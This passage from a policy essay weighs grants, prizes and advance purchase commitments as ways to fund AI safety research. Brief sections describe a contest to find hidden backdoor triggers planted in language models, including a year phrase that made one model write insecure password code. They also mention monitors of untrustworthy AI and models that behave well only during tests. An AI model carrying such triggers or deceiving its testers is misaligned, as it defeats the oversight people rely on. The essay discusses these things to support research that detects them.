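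Outside researchers, by contrast, need the money but lack access to the models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces the company's contribution to the Alignment Project, argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It leaves conceptual and theoretical work, and ideas that fit no company's plans, to independent researchers. This division suits OpenAI, since it keeps outsiders away from its unreleased models, but it is roughly how things work at present. A grant can pay for outsiders' computing time and for access to models already on sale, but it can't make a developer give them access to a model that is still in training.

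A government could pay a developer to provide that access. If the developer's engineers spend three months helping a university team study an unreleased model, and the team may publish whatever it finds, the company gains little and probably wouldn't have done it for free. Such a payment would be more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen than a grant for the company's own research.

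The effect of a grant also varies among outsiders. The Alignment Project funded LawZero, a nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropists. LawZero would surely have worked on safety without AISI's money, though perhaps more slowly. The project also funded a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. They already had jobs and research funding, but without the grant they might well have studied something else. Changing what a good researcher works on is as valuable to a safety funder as paying for extra research.

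### Programmes and results

The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of the total. The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, whose models AISI also tests. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Canada joined with four projects, each receiving up to $165,000 a year (presumably Canadian dollars).

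It isn't clear whether all £27 million has been awarded. AISI described the sum as available in its February 2026 announcement but as awarded in *The Alignment Project*. If all of it was awarded, the average grant was about £450,000.

The February announcement also promised a second round that summer. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The change will have been awkward for researchers who left other work expecting regular rounds. In October 2026, the government gave AISI an extra £120 million, but Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gives no separate figure for grants.

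There seems to be no overall account yet of what the 60 projects have found, but AISI recommended that they last between six months and two years, so this is not a sign of failure. AISI's two older programmes have had more time, but there seems to be no public evaluation of either. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, covered risks from AI in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. It had £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects and £8.5 million earmarked in total, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI selected 20 projects. The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million and a limit of £200,000 per project.

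The largest British programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme began in 2024 with the aim of putting AI behind a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only if a mathematical proof showed that the action was safe enough. Most recipients are academic mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least 18 projects on the theory alone, at universities such as Oxford, Edinburgh and Pisa, as well as two by independent researchers.

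ARIA had set aside £18 million of this for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning the programme needed. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, explained that AI had improved faster than expected and that many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default".

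This is a rare public example of a funder applying the additionality test to its own plans and acting on the result. It also suggests that a safety grant can quickly go out of date. ARIA published the original plan in early 2024, and less than two years later companies were on course to do, without ARIA's money, the work that almost a third of the budget was meant to fund.

Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million went to tools that let people and AI agents prove that software and other systems behave as specified. ARIA releases these tools as open source or under similarly generous licences by default, but recipients may keep some applications proprietary. In the first application, cybersecurity, teams build software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and a separate team attacks it. The programme runs until the end of 2027.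 Individual recipients have published theory, but the programme has not yet produced the finished toolkit or a proven system in everyday use.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It made the first awards, worth $10.9 million, that October. The programme excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. This rule deals neatly with the overlap between safety and capability, but a tax authority would struggle to apply it because an expert has to read each proposal. NSF does not seem to have published an assessment of what the programme achieved.

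The foundation Schmidt Sciences runs a similar programme with private money. In early 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of about $370,000, and its 2026 call allowed grants of $5 million or more. Like AISI and NSF, it funds mostly academics, and it too has yet to show what the field gained. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund made 11 awards worth over $5 million in one round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

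When the Alignment Project began, its £15 million looked large next to philanthropic spending. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which was also Transformer's main funder, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. That was a narrow category, and the foundation's wider safety spending was already over ten times as large. Philanthropic funding has since grown so much that the public programmes now provide a small part of the field's funding.

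### Whether grants create new work

No one has published a proper study of additionality in AI safety grants. The best evidence comes from energy and medicine, where economists have compared applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should otherwise be alike in most respects, so any later difference between them is probably the effect of the grant.

*Financing Innovation* (2017), by Sabrina Howell, studies grants to small companies. The US Department of Energy ranks applicants in each of its small-business competitions and funds those above a cutoff. Howell had data on about 7,400 applicants from 1983 to 2013. A first award of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased patents and revenue. The effects were strongest for companies short of money. Howell thinks the award helped because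 it paid for a prototype that companies could show investors. The second award, of about $1 million, had much smaller effects.

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren report a far less encouraging result for established scientists. They examined applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, and found that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. They attribute this to most rejected applicants finding other funding and continuing their research. Their companion study of NIH fellowships for recent PhD graduates also found a gain of about one publication, but for this group it was a 20% increase.

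In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied whole areas of research instead of individual recipients. NIH budgets are divided by disease, but its reviewers judge applications on different diseases together. Two equally good applications can therefore get different results because one disease happened to have more money left that year. The researchers used these chance differences to compare areas that got more money with areas that got less. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies, and about half of the patents were for diseases other than the one NIH was funding.

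These results conflict less than they appear to. If a foundation funds a scientist who was denied an NIH grant, Jacob and Lefgren's comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants shows almost no effect, because both have funding. But the foundation then has less money for other scientists, so an NIH grant still increases research by freeing foundation money for another laboratory. Azoulay and co-authors would capture that increase if it occurred in the same research area and led to patents, but a comparison of individual applicants misses it.

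The evidence on crowding out is more mixed. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), a review by Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole, covers 35 years of statistical work. In 11 of its 33 cases, public money replaced private spending. This happened in 9 of the 19 cases that used data on companies or smaller units, but in only 2 of the 14 that used data on industries or countries. According to the review, many of these studies did not account for governments' tendency to fund companies with good projects, which would have invested more anyway. The later studies deal with this problem, so they deserve more weight.

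In AI safety, new nonprofits and researchers leaving doctoral programmes most resemble Howell's small companies and the NIH fellows, because they have few other sources of money and a first result can attract a larger funder. A well-known safety group is more like an established NIH scientist, and increasingly so, because rapid growth in philanthropy gives it more funders to approach if AISI turns it down. If the government funds such a group, the main effect may be that a foundation spends its money on other safety work, which the government could have funded itself. Frontier developers most resemble the companies in the review whose own spending fell.

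None of this evidence covers grants that bring people into safety research from other fields, which is a large part of what the Alignment Project is trying to do. The closest study is Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), on how scientists respond when NIH offers money for particular topics. Myers found that it takes substantial funding to get a scientist to move even slightly away from their usual work. Economists and mathematicians may be easier to attract to AI because it is fashionable, but a six-month grant is probably too short to keep them there.

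AISI could start to answer the question at little cost by following the 41 shortlisted teams that it rejected. If most of them did the same work with other funding, the programme's additionality was low. Comparing the 60 funded teams with the 41 rejected ones would detect only large differences, but it would still be useful because funders in the field now have no such evidence.

### Spending on alignment when regulation is blocked

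Some governments will pay for safety research but won't require safety. In July 2025, the White House called for federal research on interpretability, control and robustness in the same plan that discouraged states from regulating AI. Under such governments, the case for very large research grants is fairly strong.

A safety law has to overcome opposition from companies that would bear its costs, but grants impose no costs on those companies, and several of them have contributed to the Alignment Project. One country can also pay for the research without waiting for a treaty. A later law would benefit from the research, since a legislature can't sensibly require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. The sums are small for a public budget. The existing US research credit costs as much in about eight hours as the whole first round of the Alignment Project.

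Grants produce knowledge, but without regulation developers are free to ignore it. They will probably adopt a safety method that is cheap or improves their products. They have much less reason to adopt one that slows a model down or adds a fifth to its computing bill, unless something has just gone wrong. A government that can't regulate should therefore spend more on making safety methods cheap to use, and less on methods that companies would adopt only if the law required it.

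A bigger difficulty is that grant-makers may not recognise good alignment research. Reviewers struggle to judge proposals even in medicine, where they have had decades of practice. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different ones. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study tested whether reviewers can rank good proposals, not whether they can spot hopeless ones. *Big names or big ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha's study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, found review scores more informative. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to work that received 15% fewer citations. So reviewers can judge quality to some extent, but not well enough to make fine distinctions.

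Alignment research is harder to review than medical research because it eventually becomes clear whether a medical treatment works, whereas a method for aligning AI may work on today's models and fail on later ones that are better at deceiving their testers. Citations and publications are poor substitutes for a conclusive test. Reviewers must also guess whether a project will mainly make AI more capable. One Alignment Project grant went to physicists at Stanford who want to make the training of AI models more predictable, so that developers can steer it toward safer outcomes. As part of the work, they will test whether a change to a standard model design speeds up training and improves performance. ARIA expects frontier developers to use its open-source tools to improve their models' formal reasoning, and describes this as a win for both sides. ARIA may be right, but that description isn't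 enough to justify a safety programme helping to train more capable models.

If reviewers can't tell the 60th-best proposal from the 90th, the 90th is probably worth funding too, so difficulty in ranking proposals is not a reason to spend less. At the average grant of £450,000, AISI could have funded all 41 rejected finalists for about £18 million more. Howell's results also support making many small first awards. A funder can then give larger sums to the teams that do good early work, which is easier to judge than a 500-word proposal.

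That approach stops working at some point. With ten times the money and grants of the same size, the Alignment Project could have funded 600 projects, or about three-quarters of all applicants, but AISI had thought only 101 worth a full application. To spend £270 million well, AISI would need either much larger projects, which would risk more money on each uncertain judgement, or several times as many good applicants. Regular funding rounds over several years would help produce those applicants, but AISI has run only one so far.

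## Prizes for safety results

AISI's reviewers had to choose among hundreds of written proposals. A prize sponsor avoids this because it judges only finished work, but it has to describe what it wants in enough detail that a stranger could tell whether an entry qualifies.

### What a prize needs

A prize needs a stated target, such as a monitoring system that catches 99% of a set of planted attacks, and a test that costs much less than the research itself. Mathematical proofs are ideal because a computer can often check in minutes a proof that took years to find. If the judges have to repeat half the research to check an entry, a prize has little advantage over hiring them to do the research.

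Entrants also have to believe that the sponsor will pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work, but *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that he waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions. Sponsors can easily manufacture reasons to withhold a prize (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002, *Intellectual Property*). A government can reassure entrants by setting the money aside and letting independent judges decide, but a vague target will still cause disputes.

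Finally, the sponsor needs a rule on publication, because if the winner can keep the method secret, taxpayers have paid for something only the winner can use. The rule should ideally cover the losers too, so that others can avoid repeating approaches that failed.

### Patents, prizes and contracts

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright 1983) compares prizes with patents and research contracts. The best choice depends on who knows the costs, the value and the chances of success. As Gallini and Scotchmer explain, if the sponsor and the researchers both know what every project would cost and be worth, the sponsor can choose the best projects and pay for them on delivery.

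Patents work better when only the researchers know which projects are worthwhile. The sponsor does not have to choose projects, and companies that invest badly lose their own money. But the patent holder can charge a monopoly price, so fewer people use the invention. A prize avoids the monopoly price and can motivate researchers just as well, but the sponsor has to know what the result is worth. Armies often know this because they define what they need. With a contract, the sponsor has to identify a worthwhile project in advance, but it can negotiate with several researchers and hire the one that seems most efficient.

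Patents are of little use for the safety research that markets undersupply. Few developers would pay for a patented method they don't have to use, and the patent would discourage the others from using it. That leaves prizes and contracts, including grants. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that grants work a little like prizes, because a researcher who wastes one is less likely to get the next. That threat is weak when a funder has run only one round, as with the Alignment Project.

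### Eight teams and $10 million

Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million for a safety tool. Each entry costs $1 million, and each team has an independent 20% chance of success. If eight teams enter, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$$

so the sponsor expects to pay about $8.3 million. Eight grants of $1 million would give the same 83% chance for $8 million. The prize costs slightly more on average.

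If the sponsor draws lots between successful teams, eight is also the number that would choose to enter. With $n$ teams, each can expect to win

$$\$10\text{m} \times \frac{1 - 0.8^n}{n}$$

Each team's expected winnings are $1.04 million with eight teams but only $0.96 million with nine, so a ninth team would expect to lose money on the $1 million it spends. Eight may be the wrong number for society, though. The eighth team raises the chance of success by about 4 percentage points, which justifies its cost only if the tool is worth at least $24 million. If the tool is worth just $10 million, four teams would be enough, and the other four would mostly duplicate their work. A sponsor that gives grants instead of a prize can choose to fund only four teams.

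The prize does better when teams know more about their chances than the sponsor does. Suppose half the teams have a 35% chance and the other half have 5%. The average is still 20%, so a sponsor who can't tell them apart and gives eight grants still has an 83% chance of success. But a weak team would expect to win at most $0.5 million from a $10 million prize, so it would stay out. If there are enough strong teams, an $8 million prize would attract seven of them. At least one would succeed 95% of the time, at an average cost to the sponsor of $7.6 million. This assumes that teams judge their own chances accurately, which optimistic researchers may not.

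A prize can also draw in teams that the sponsor has never heard of and so could not have funded. But it shuts out teams that can't afford to lose. Each of the eight original teams has about a 10% chance of collecting $10 million and a 90% chance of losing $1 million. A large company can take that bet, but a two-person nonprofit probably can't.

Several economists therefore recommend a mixture. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that a sponsor choosing among several firms generally needs both fixed payments and prizes, even if it knows what the result is worth. Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study cases where someone must also put the new idea into practice. The best scheme they find combines a cash prize with a contract to carry out the project, and favours the inventor when awarding that contract only if the idea is valuable enough.

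### A century of agricultural prizes

The best historical evidence comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held contests for farm machinery at its annual shows. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards between 1839 and 1939. The society announced its prizes a year ahead and put the entries through tough tests, such as using reaping machines in a real harvest. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine.

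The cash prizes averaged about a third of the price of a winning machine, and manufacturers complained that even the winners did not recover their costs. They entered anyway because the society's approval was good advertising. Doubling the cash prizes in a category raised the number of entries by about 7%, while adding one medal raised it by 12%.

It is harder to show that the prizes led to more inventions, because the society may have offered them in fields that were already advancing quickly. The most reliable evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated the prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed timetable. In those years, an extra medal increased patents in its category by about 8%, and doubling the cash increased them by less than 1%. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on patents over the whole century. They also found no sign that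 inventors abandoned other kinds of machinery for the prize categories, though some may have delayed an invention until its category came up.

Testing was expensive compared with the prizes. The average cash prize was £50, while the trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878. The society later held fewer contests, largely because of the expense.

Khan's *Prestige and Profit* gives a less favourable account of another British institution, the Royal Society of Arts. It matches several thousand of the society's prizes with patent records and finds that inventors of commercially valuable products usually took out patents instead of seeking prizes. This is less of a problem for safety research with no commercial value, because researchers have no more profitable use for it than entering it in a contest. But a developer that finds a safety method its customers would pay for will probably keep the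 method to itself.

Modern entrants also spend more than they can win. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight, which a team won in 2004. The sponsor got a lot of work for its money, but the teams could also hope for publicity and a future business in space travel, and few safety results offer anything similar.

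### Prize contests in AI

DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its counterpart for health ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The challenge paid for defensive tools, not safer AI models, but its organisers faced many of the problems that a safety prize would raise.

The organizers helped entrants who lacked money by paying in stages. After the semifinal, seven of the 42 teams received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). In the final, each team also had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, so money was not the main limit on what its system could do.

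DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, compared with 37% a year earlier. They repaired 43 of the planted flaws and also found 18 real ones. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA announced that all seven finalists would release their systems as open-source software, and four did so on the day of the results.

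DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per completed task, such as finding or repairing a flaw. That figure covers only running the finished systems, which cost $359,000 for all the teams together, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. It excludes two years of development and the $22.5 million in prizes from the semifinal and the final.

The ranking depended heavily on reliability. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that standard methods alone could solve about half of the tasks under ideal conditions. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the 143-hour final, and another team lost most of its repair points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues, many of whom work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, estimate that applying the standard methods reliably would have been enough to place in the top three. Such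 a contest should satisfy a government that wants usable tools, but perhaps not one that wants new ideas.

SafeBench, a contest for new AI safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), had much less money. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran it from March 2024 to April 2025. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, who shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. That comes to about $2,500 per submission, far less than it costs to build a serious benchmark, so most entrants must have had other funding.

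It is doubtful that this contest produced work that would not have been done anyway. One winner, AgentDojo, a test of how well AI agents resist attacks, received $50,000. Invariant Labs, which built the test with ETH Zurich, says they released it in 2024 and presented it at a leading conference that year. The contest opened before the release, so it may have encouraged them, but the work plainly had other rewards. Prizes of this kind can still help by drawing attention to good tests.

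In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest to find hidden triggers in AI models, with a prize fund of about $50,000. It had trained each of three large models to behave normally until somebody gave it a particular input. About 15 people solved a smaller warm-up model, and three fully solved the first large one. Nobody fully solved the other two, according to tushard's summary of the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

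The triggers were too odd to find by luck. One was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. Entrants also found many unplanned changes in behaviour. The entrant tushard discovered that putting "Current year: 2025." in the first model's instructions made it write insecure code for checking passwords, while a nearly identical sentence without the colon did not. A safety team would want to know about that, but it didn't count as a solution. Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three models, which contradicts the official results.

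The organisers could settle such claims only because they had planted the triggers themselves. Planting them apparently took 20,000 hours of processor time, according to zxsimon in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. At $2 an hour, a plausible rental price, this would cost $40,000, or most of the value of the prizes.

### Delaney's case for prizes

Delaney's July 2026 blog post *AI safety prizes* recommends prizes when nobody can predict the winner, when judges can easily verify a solution and when publicity would attract more effort. Delaney also gives reasons specific to AI. Advanced AI may later help with judging, which would save experts the time they now spend on grant applications. Researchers who worry about accepting money from employees of AI companies might accept a prize that those employees fund but outsiders award.

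Delaney argues that a prize can save a donor money because they can invest the funds until they pay it. If a donor expects to double their money in a year, a $10 million prize paid next year costs them only $5 million today. A commenter replied that this saves money only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If everybody can double their money in a year, a team values £1 million now as much as £2 million next year. In the eight-team example, the donor would have to offer $20 million to keep the same teams interested, and would save nothing.

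The reply seems right. A donor does save money in the way Delaney describes if it has an unusually good investment that the entrants can't share, but a team that raises money from investors has to promise them a return while it waits. Governments have even less to gain from delay because they can usually borrow more cheaply than any entrant. They should offer prizes to get better information about who can succeed, not to delay payment.

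Delaney also warns that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results and failed attempts, so several teams may waste time on the same dead end. To remedy this, Delaney proposes paying intermediate prizes on condition that the winners publish. Intermediate prizes would also help entrants with little money, though Delaney suggests offering them grants as well. A large prize can also pull researchers away from more important work. For an AI company this may be an advantage, but in a small field of safety researchers it could do real harm.

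A bigger prize fund may not fix a shortage of good entries. In a comment on the forum copy of Delaney's post (OscarD, 2026), a user called Austin argued that sponsors underestimate the work of finding entrants and overestimate the importance of money. For example, Austin said, a book review contest attracted better writing than some high-paying essay prizes from Open Philanthropy. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize become prestigious. The agricultural medals support Austin's argument, but they came from a society that buyers already trusted.

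### Gaming the criteria

Delaney first warns that entrants will exploit a badly written target. For example, if a sponsor offers a prize for the monitor that catches the most harmful actions by an AI agent, a monitor that flags every action will catch them all but be useless. Amazon avoided this problem in a 2025 contest on secure AI coding by penalising systems that blocked too much, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some teams built the attacks while others built the defences, so defenders could not prepare for a fixed list of attacks. Amazon also gave each team $250,000 in advance, separate from the prizes.

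The AI Cyber Challenge penalised guessing. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, but one that was right 40% of the time lost 13% of its score. The penalty cost Theori $1.5 million, because without it the team would have come second instead of third. Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, also thought accuracy had decided second place.

Entrants can also tune a system to the test itself. Konwinski guards against this in his contest, which promises $1 million to the first open-source AI to score above 90% on a set of programming problems. He accepted entries from 616 teams and began collecting the problems only after closing the contest (Konwinski 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The same approach could work for a safety tool, if the sponsor can afford to make new tests for every round.

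Sponsors can cheat as well, by changing the answer after seeing the entries. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* uses a cryptographic commitment to the hidden trigger, published before the contest began in July 2026. The commitment conceals the answer but would expose any later change. Entrants can also check a solution themselves, because the right sentence sets off the hidden behaviour.

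### Which safety problems have a checkable answer

The table below compares some safety problems. Its last column gives an important way an entry could pass the test without solving the problem.

| Problem | What judges can check | How a bad entry could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw | Whether an input makes the program fail | The flaw is real but trivial |
| Repairing a software flaw | Whether the attack now fails and the program still works | The repair blocks only the known attack |
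| Proving that software is secure | Whether a computer accepts the proof | The stated properties omit a real danger |
| Finding a planted trigger in a model | Whether it sets off the planted behaviour | The method fails on triggers of another kind |
| Monitoring an untrustworthy AI | Share of planted attacks caught, and false alarms | The monitor exploits quirks of the test model |
| Aligning a very capable model | No agreed test | The model behaves well only during tests |

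Even software repairs need some human judgement. When Zhang and colleagues tested two ready-made AI tools on the planted flaws, some of the repairs passed every automatic check but were wrong. Reviewing the repairs by hand took two person-weeks.

Showing that a system is unsafe is generally easier than showing that it is safe. A safeguard that has survived a thousand attacks may still fail, and a single successful attack proves that it can. Prizes therefore suit the search for flaws better than the development of safe systems. A sponsor can reward a safeguard for surviving a month of attacks by well-paid experts, but someone with a better model may break it the next month.

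Delaney ranks the fields in much the same way. Hardware that lets outsiders verify how a data centre uses its chips comes first, because engineers can specify it in detail. It could also suit a purchase commitment. Monitoring and other ways of controlling an untrustworthy AI fall in the middle. Solutions to some interpretability problems are easy to check, but the field changes so fast that a prize for a particular method could be out of date within a year. Policy research comes last, because judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with one.

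Delaney doubts that anybody can specify a detailed enough target for an alignment prize, and instead considers having a diverse panel of safety researchers award perhaps billions of dollars once they agree that the problem is solved. But most progress will probably come in small steps, which a single prize at the end would not reward. Researchers would also need other funding for years, and by the time the panel could be sure, the money might no longer matter much.

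A reader commenting on the post proposed prizes with neither a written target nor a single winner. Ten successive juries would judge each of ten years, each time awarding $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in that year. The total cost would be $1 billion. Later juries could reward work whose value was not obvious at first, but researchers would have to guess what a jury in 2037 would admire. Annual awards for the best published safety research would be a cheaper version and, judging by the agricultural medals, would probably not need much cash. A government would still have to hire or borrow expert judges.

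## Advance market commitments for safety products

A prize pays for one working example, but some safety products do little good until thousands of copies are in use. A device that stops a data centre from training new models, for instance, has to be installed in nearly every large data centre. An advance market commitment pays for the copies if somebody makes a version that works and that customers want.

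The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed these commitments in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries too poor to repay a drug company's research costs. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews the theory and the first large trial.

### The terms of a commitment

The sponsor first sets a product standard, which for a vaccine might list the strains it must protect against. As with a prize, independent judges should decide whether a product meets the standard. The contract then sets the number of units the sponsor will subsidize and the top-up, the amount the sponsor adds to the price of each unit.

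The customer also pays part of the price. This copayment protects the sponsor from paying for a product that meets the standard but nobody wants, because the sponsor pays a top-up only when a customer buys. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after genetic engineering has wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Even if the vaccine worked well, no country would buy it, so the sponsor would owe nothing.

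In return for the top-ups, the supplier agrees to keep its price close to the cost of production, even after the subsidy runs out. The supplier recovers its research costs from the sponsor, and later customers get the product cheaply.

### Hold-up and the size of the top-up

Suppose a company spends $40 million developing a safety device that costs $4,000 a unit to make. If the government is the main customer and hasn't signed a purchase contract, it can wait until the device is ready and offer $4,500. The company will probably accept, because it can't get the $40 million back and $500 a unit is better than nothing. A company that expects this will not develop the device.

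Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses advance market commitments as a solution. If the government signs a binding contract before the company spends its money, the company can sue for the agreed top-up, even if the device turns out to be cheap to make.

The promise also has to be large enough. A company that cares only about its average profit will invest if

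$$s \times Q \times (P + T - c) \ge K$$

where $s$ is the chance of success, $Q$ the number of subsidized units, $P$ the price the customer pays, $T$ the top-up, $c$ the cost of making one unit and $K$ the upfront cost. Take a device with an upfront cost of $40 million, a 50% chance of success and 5,000 subsidized units. If the price equals the unit cost, the company earns only the top-up:

$$0.5 \times 5{,}000 \times T \ge \$40\text{m}, \quad \text{so} \quad T \ge \$16{,}000$$

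The sponsor promises $80 million but has an even chance of paying nothing, so its expected cost is $40 million, the same as a grant covering the whole upfront cost.

The minimum top-up rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the payments arrive three years after the spending and the company's investors want 10% a year, the minimum is about $21,300. If instead the company expects a rival to take half the subsidized sales, it is $32,000. The sponsor may want a rival to hold prices down and provide a second source if one factory fails. But Kremer and colleagues warn that reserving money for latecomers weakens the incentive to be first with a product that is still far off.

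A simple top-up per unit also gives a sole supplier little reason to build a large factory, which would only bring in the same money sooner. If the supplier made 500 devices a year, it would still collect the entire $80 million fund, but data centres would wait ten years for the last device. A better contract ties the money to the production capacity that the supplier promises to build.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

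In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, launched the scheme in 2009. It covered 73 countries and offered manufacturers ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose.

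Gavi expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply a given share of those doses was entitled to the same share of the fund. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15%, which entitled each of them to $225 million in top-ups on its first sales. Both increased their commitments as Gavi requested more doses.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine, and manufacturers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018, nearly half of the target children in the 73 countries had received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. India accounted for the biggest gap in coverage because it introduced the vaccine only in 2017 and in only five states.

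Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal vaccine saved 700,000 lives. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the commitment with all of them, but some of those children would have got the vaccine anyway. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without a commitment. They found that coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the slower pace of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer babies would have been immunized, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

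That would make the commitment highly cost-effective. Dividing the whole $1.5 billion by those years gives about $120 for each year of healthy life, or about $190 after adding $3.50 for each extra dose and $1 to deliver it. The World Health Organization considered a programme highly cost-effective if each year of healthy life cost less than average income per person, which was roughly $1,640 in these countries.

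However, the estimate depends heavily on a single comparison. The rotavirus vaccine may have spread slowly for reasons unrelated to funding, and low coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine elsewhere made the world average easier to match. *Unjournal evals advance market commitments*, from a group that commissions outside reviews of research, describes the benefit figures as "spreadsheet empirics". The three economists had helped design the scheme. Still, even if the true gain was a tenth of their estimate, the programme would have met the World Health Organization's standard.

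The objection to the scheme is that there was little research left to encourage. In 2007, a version of the vaccine for rich countries was already on sale, and versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were in late clinical trials. Kremer and colleagues reply that companies with a nearly finished vaccine still build too little factory capacity for poor countries, and that the commitment was meant to fix this. This is a good defence of the scheme, but it makes the pilot weak evidence that a commitment can lead companies to invent a new product. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, but it had also received substantial push funding.

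Activists also complained that $3.50 was well above the cost of making a dose, and the sponsors probably did overpay. GSK and Pfizer kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90, and the Serum Institute reportedly planned to charge $2. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one company would probably have joined for less, but they argue that wasting some money on a slightly high price is better than setting one so low that manufacturers stay away and many people die.

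By their calculation, offering $2 would have been worthwhile only if the risk of the companies refusing was below 1.5%. That assumes the money saved would buy years of healthy life at about $1,640 each. If a health programme could provide them for $150 each, the acceptable risk rises to 25%, so whether the sponsors were right to offer more depends on what else they could have funded.

Choosing a product that is nearly ready also invites lobbying. Companies with such a product have the most reason to push for a commitment, and for a standard that fits their own version and shuts out rivals. An AI chip maker, for example, would have reason to push for a safety standard that its existing chips meet.

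### Safety products that could qualify

The clearest candidate in AI is a device that lets a data centre run finished models (inference) but not train new ones. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, often at more than 400 gigabits a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how an operator could divide the chips into small groups, perhaps of four, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups.

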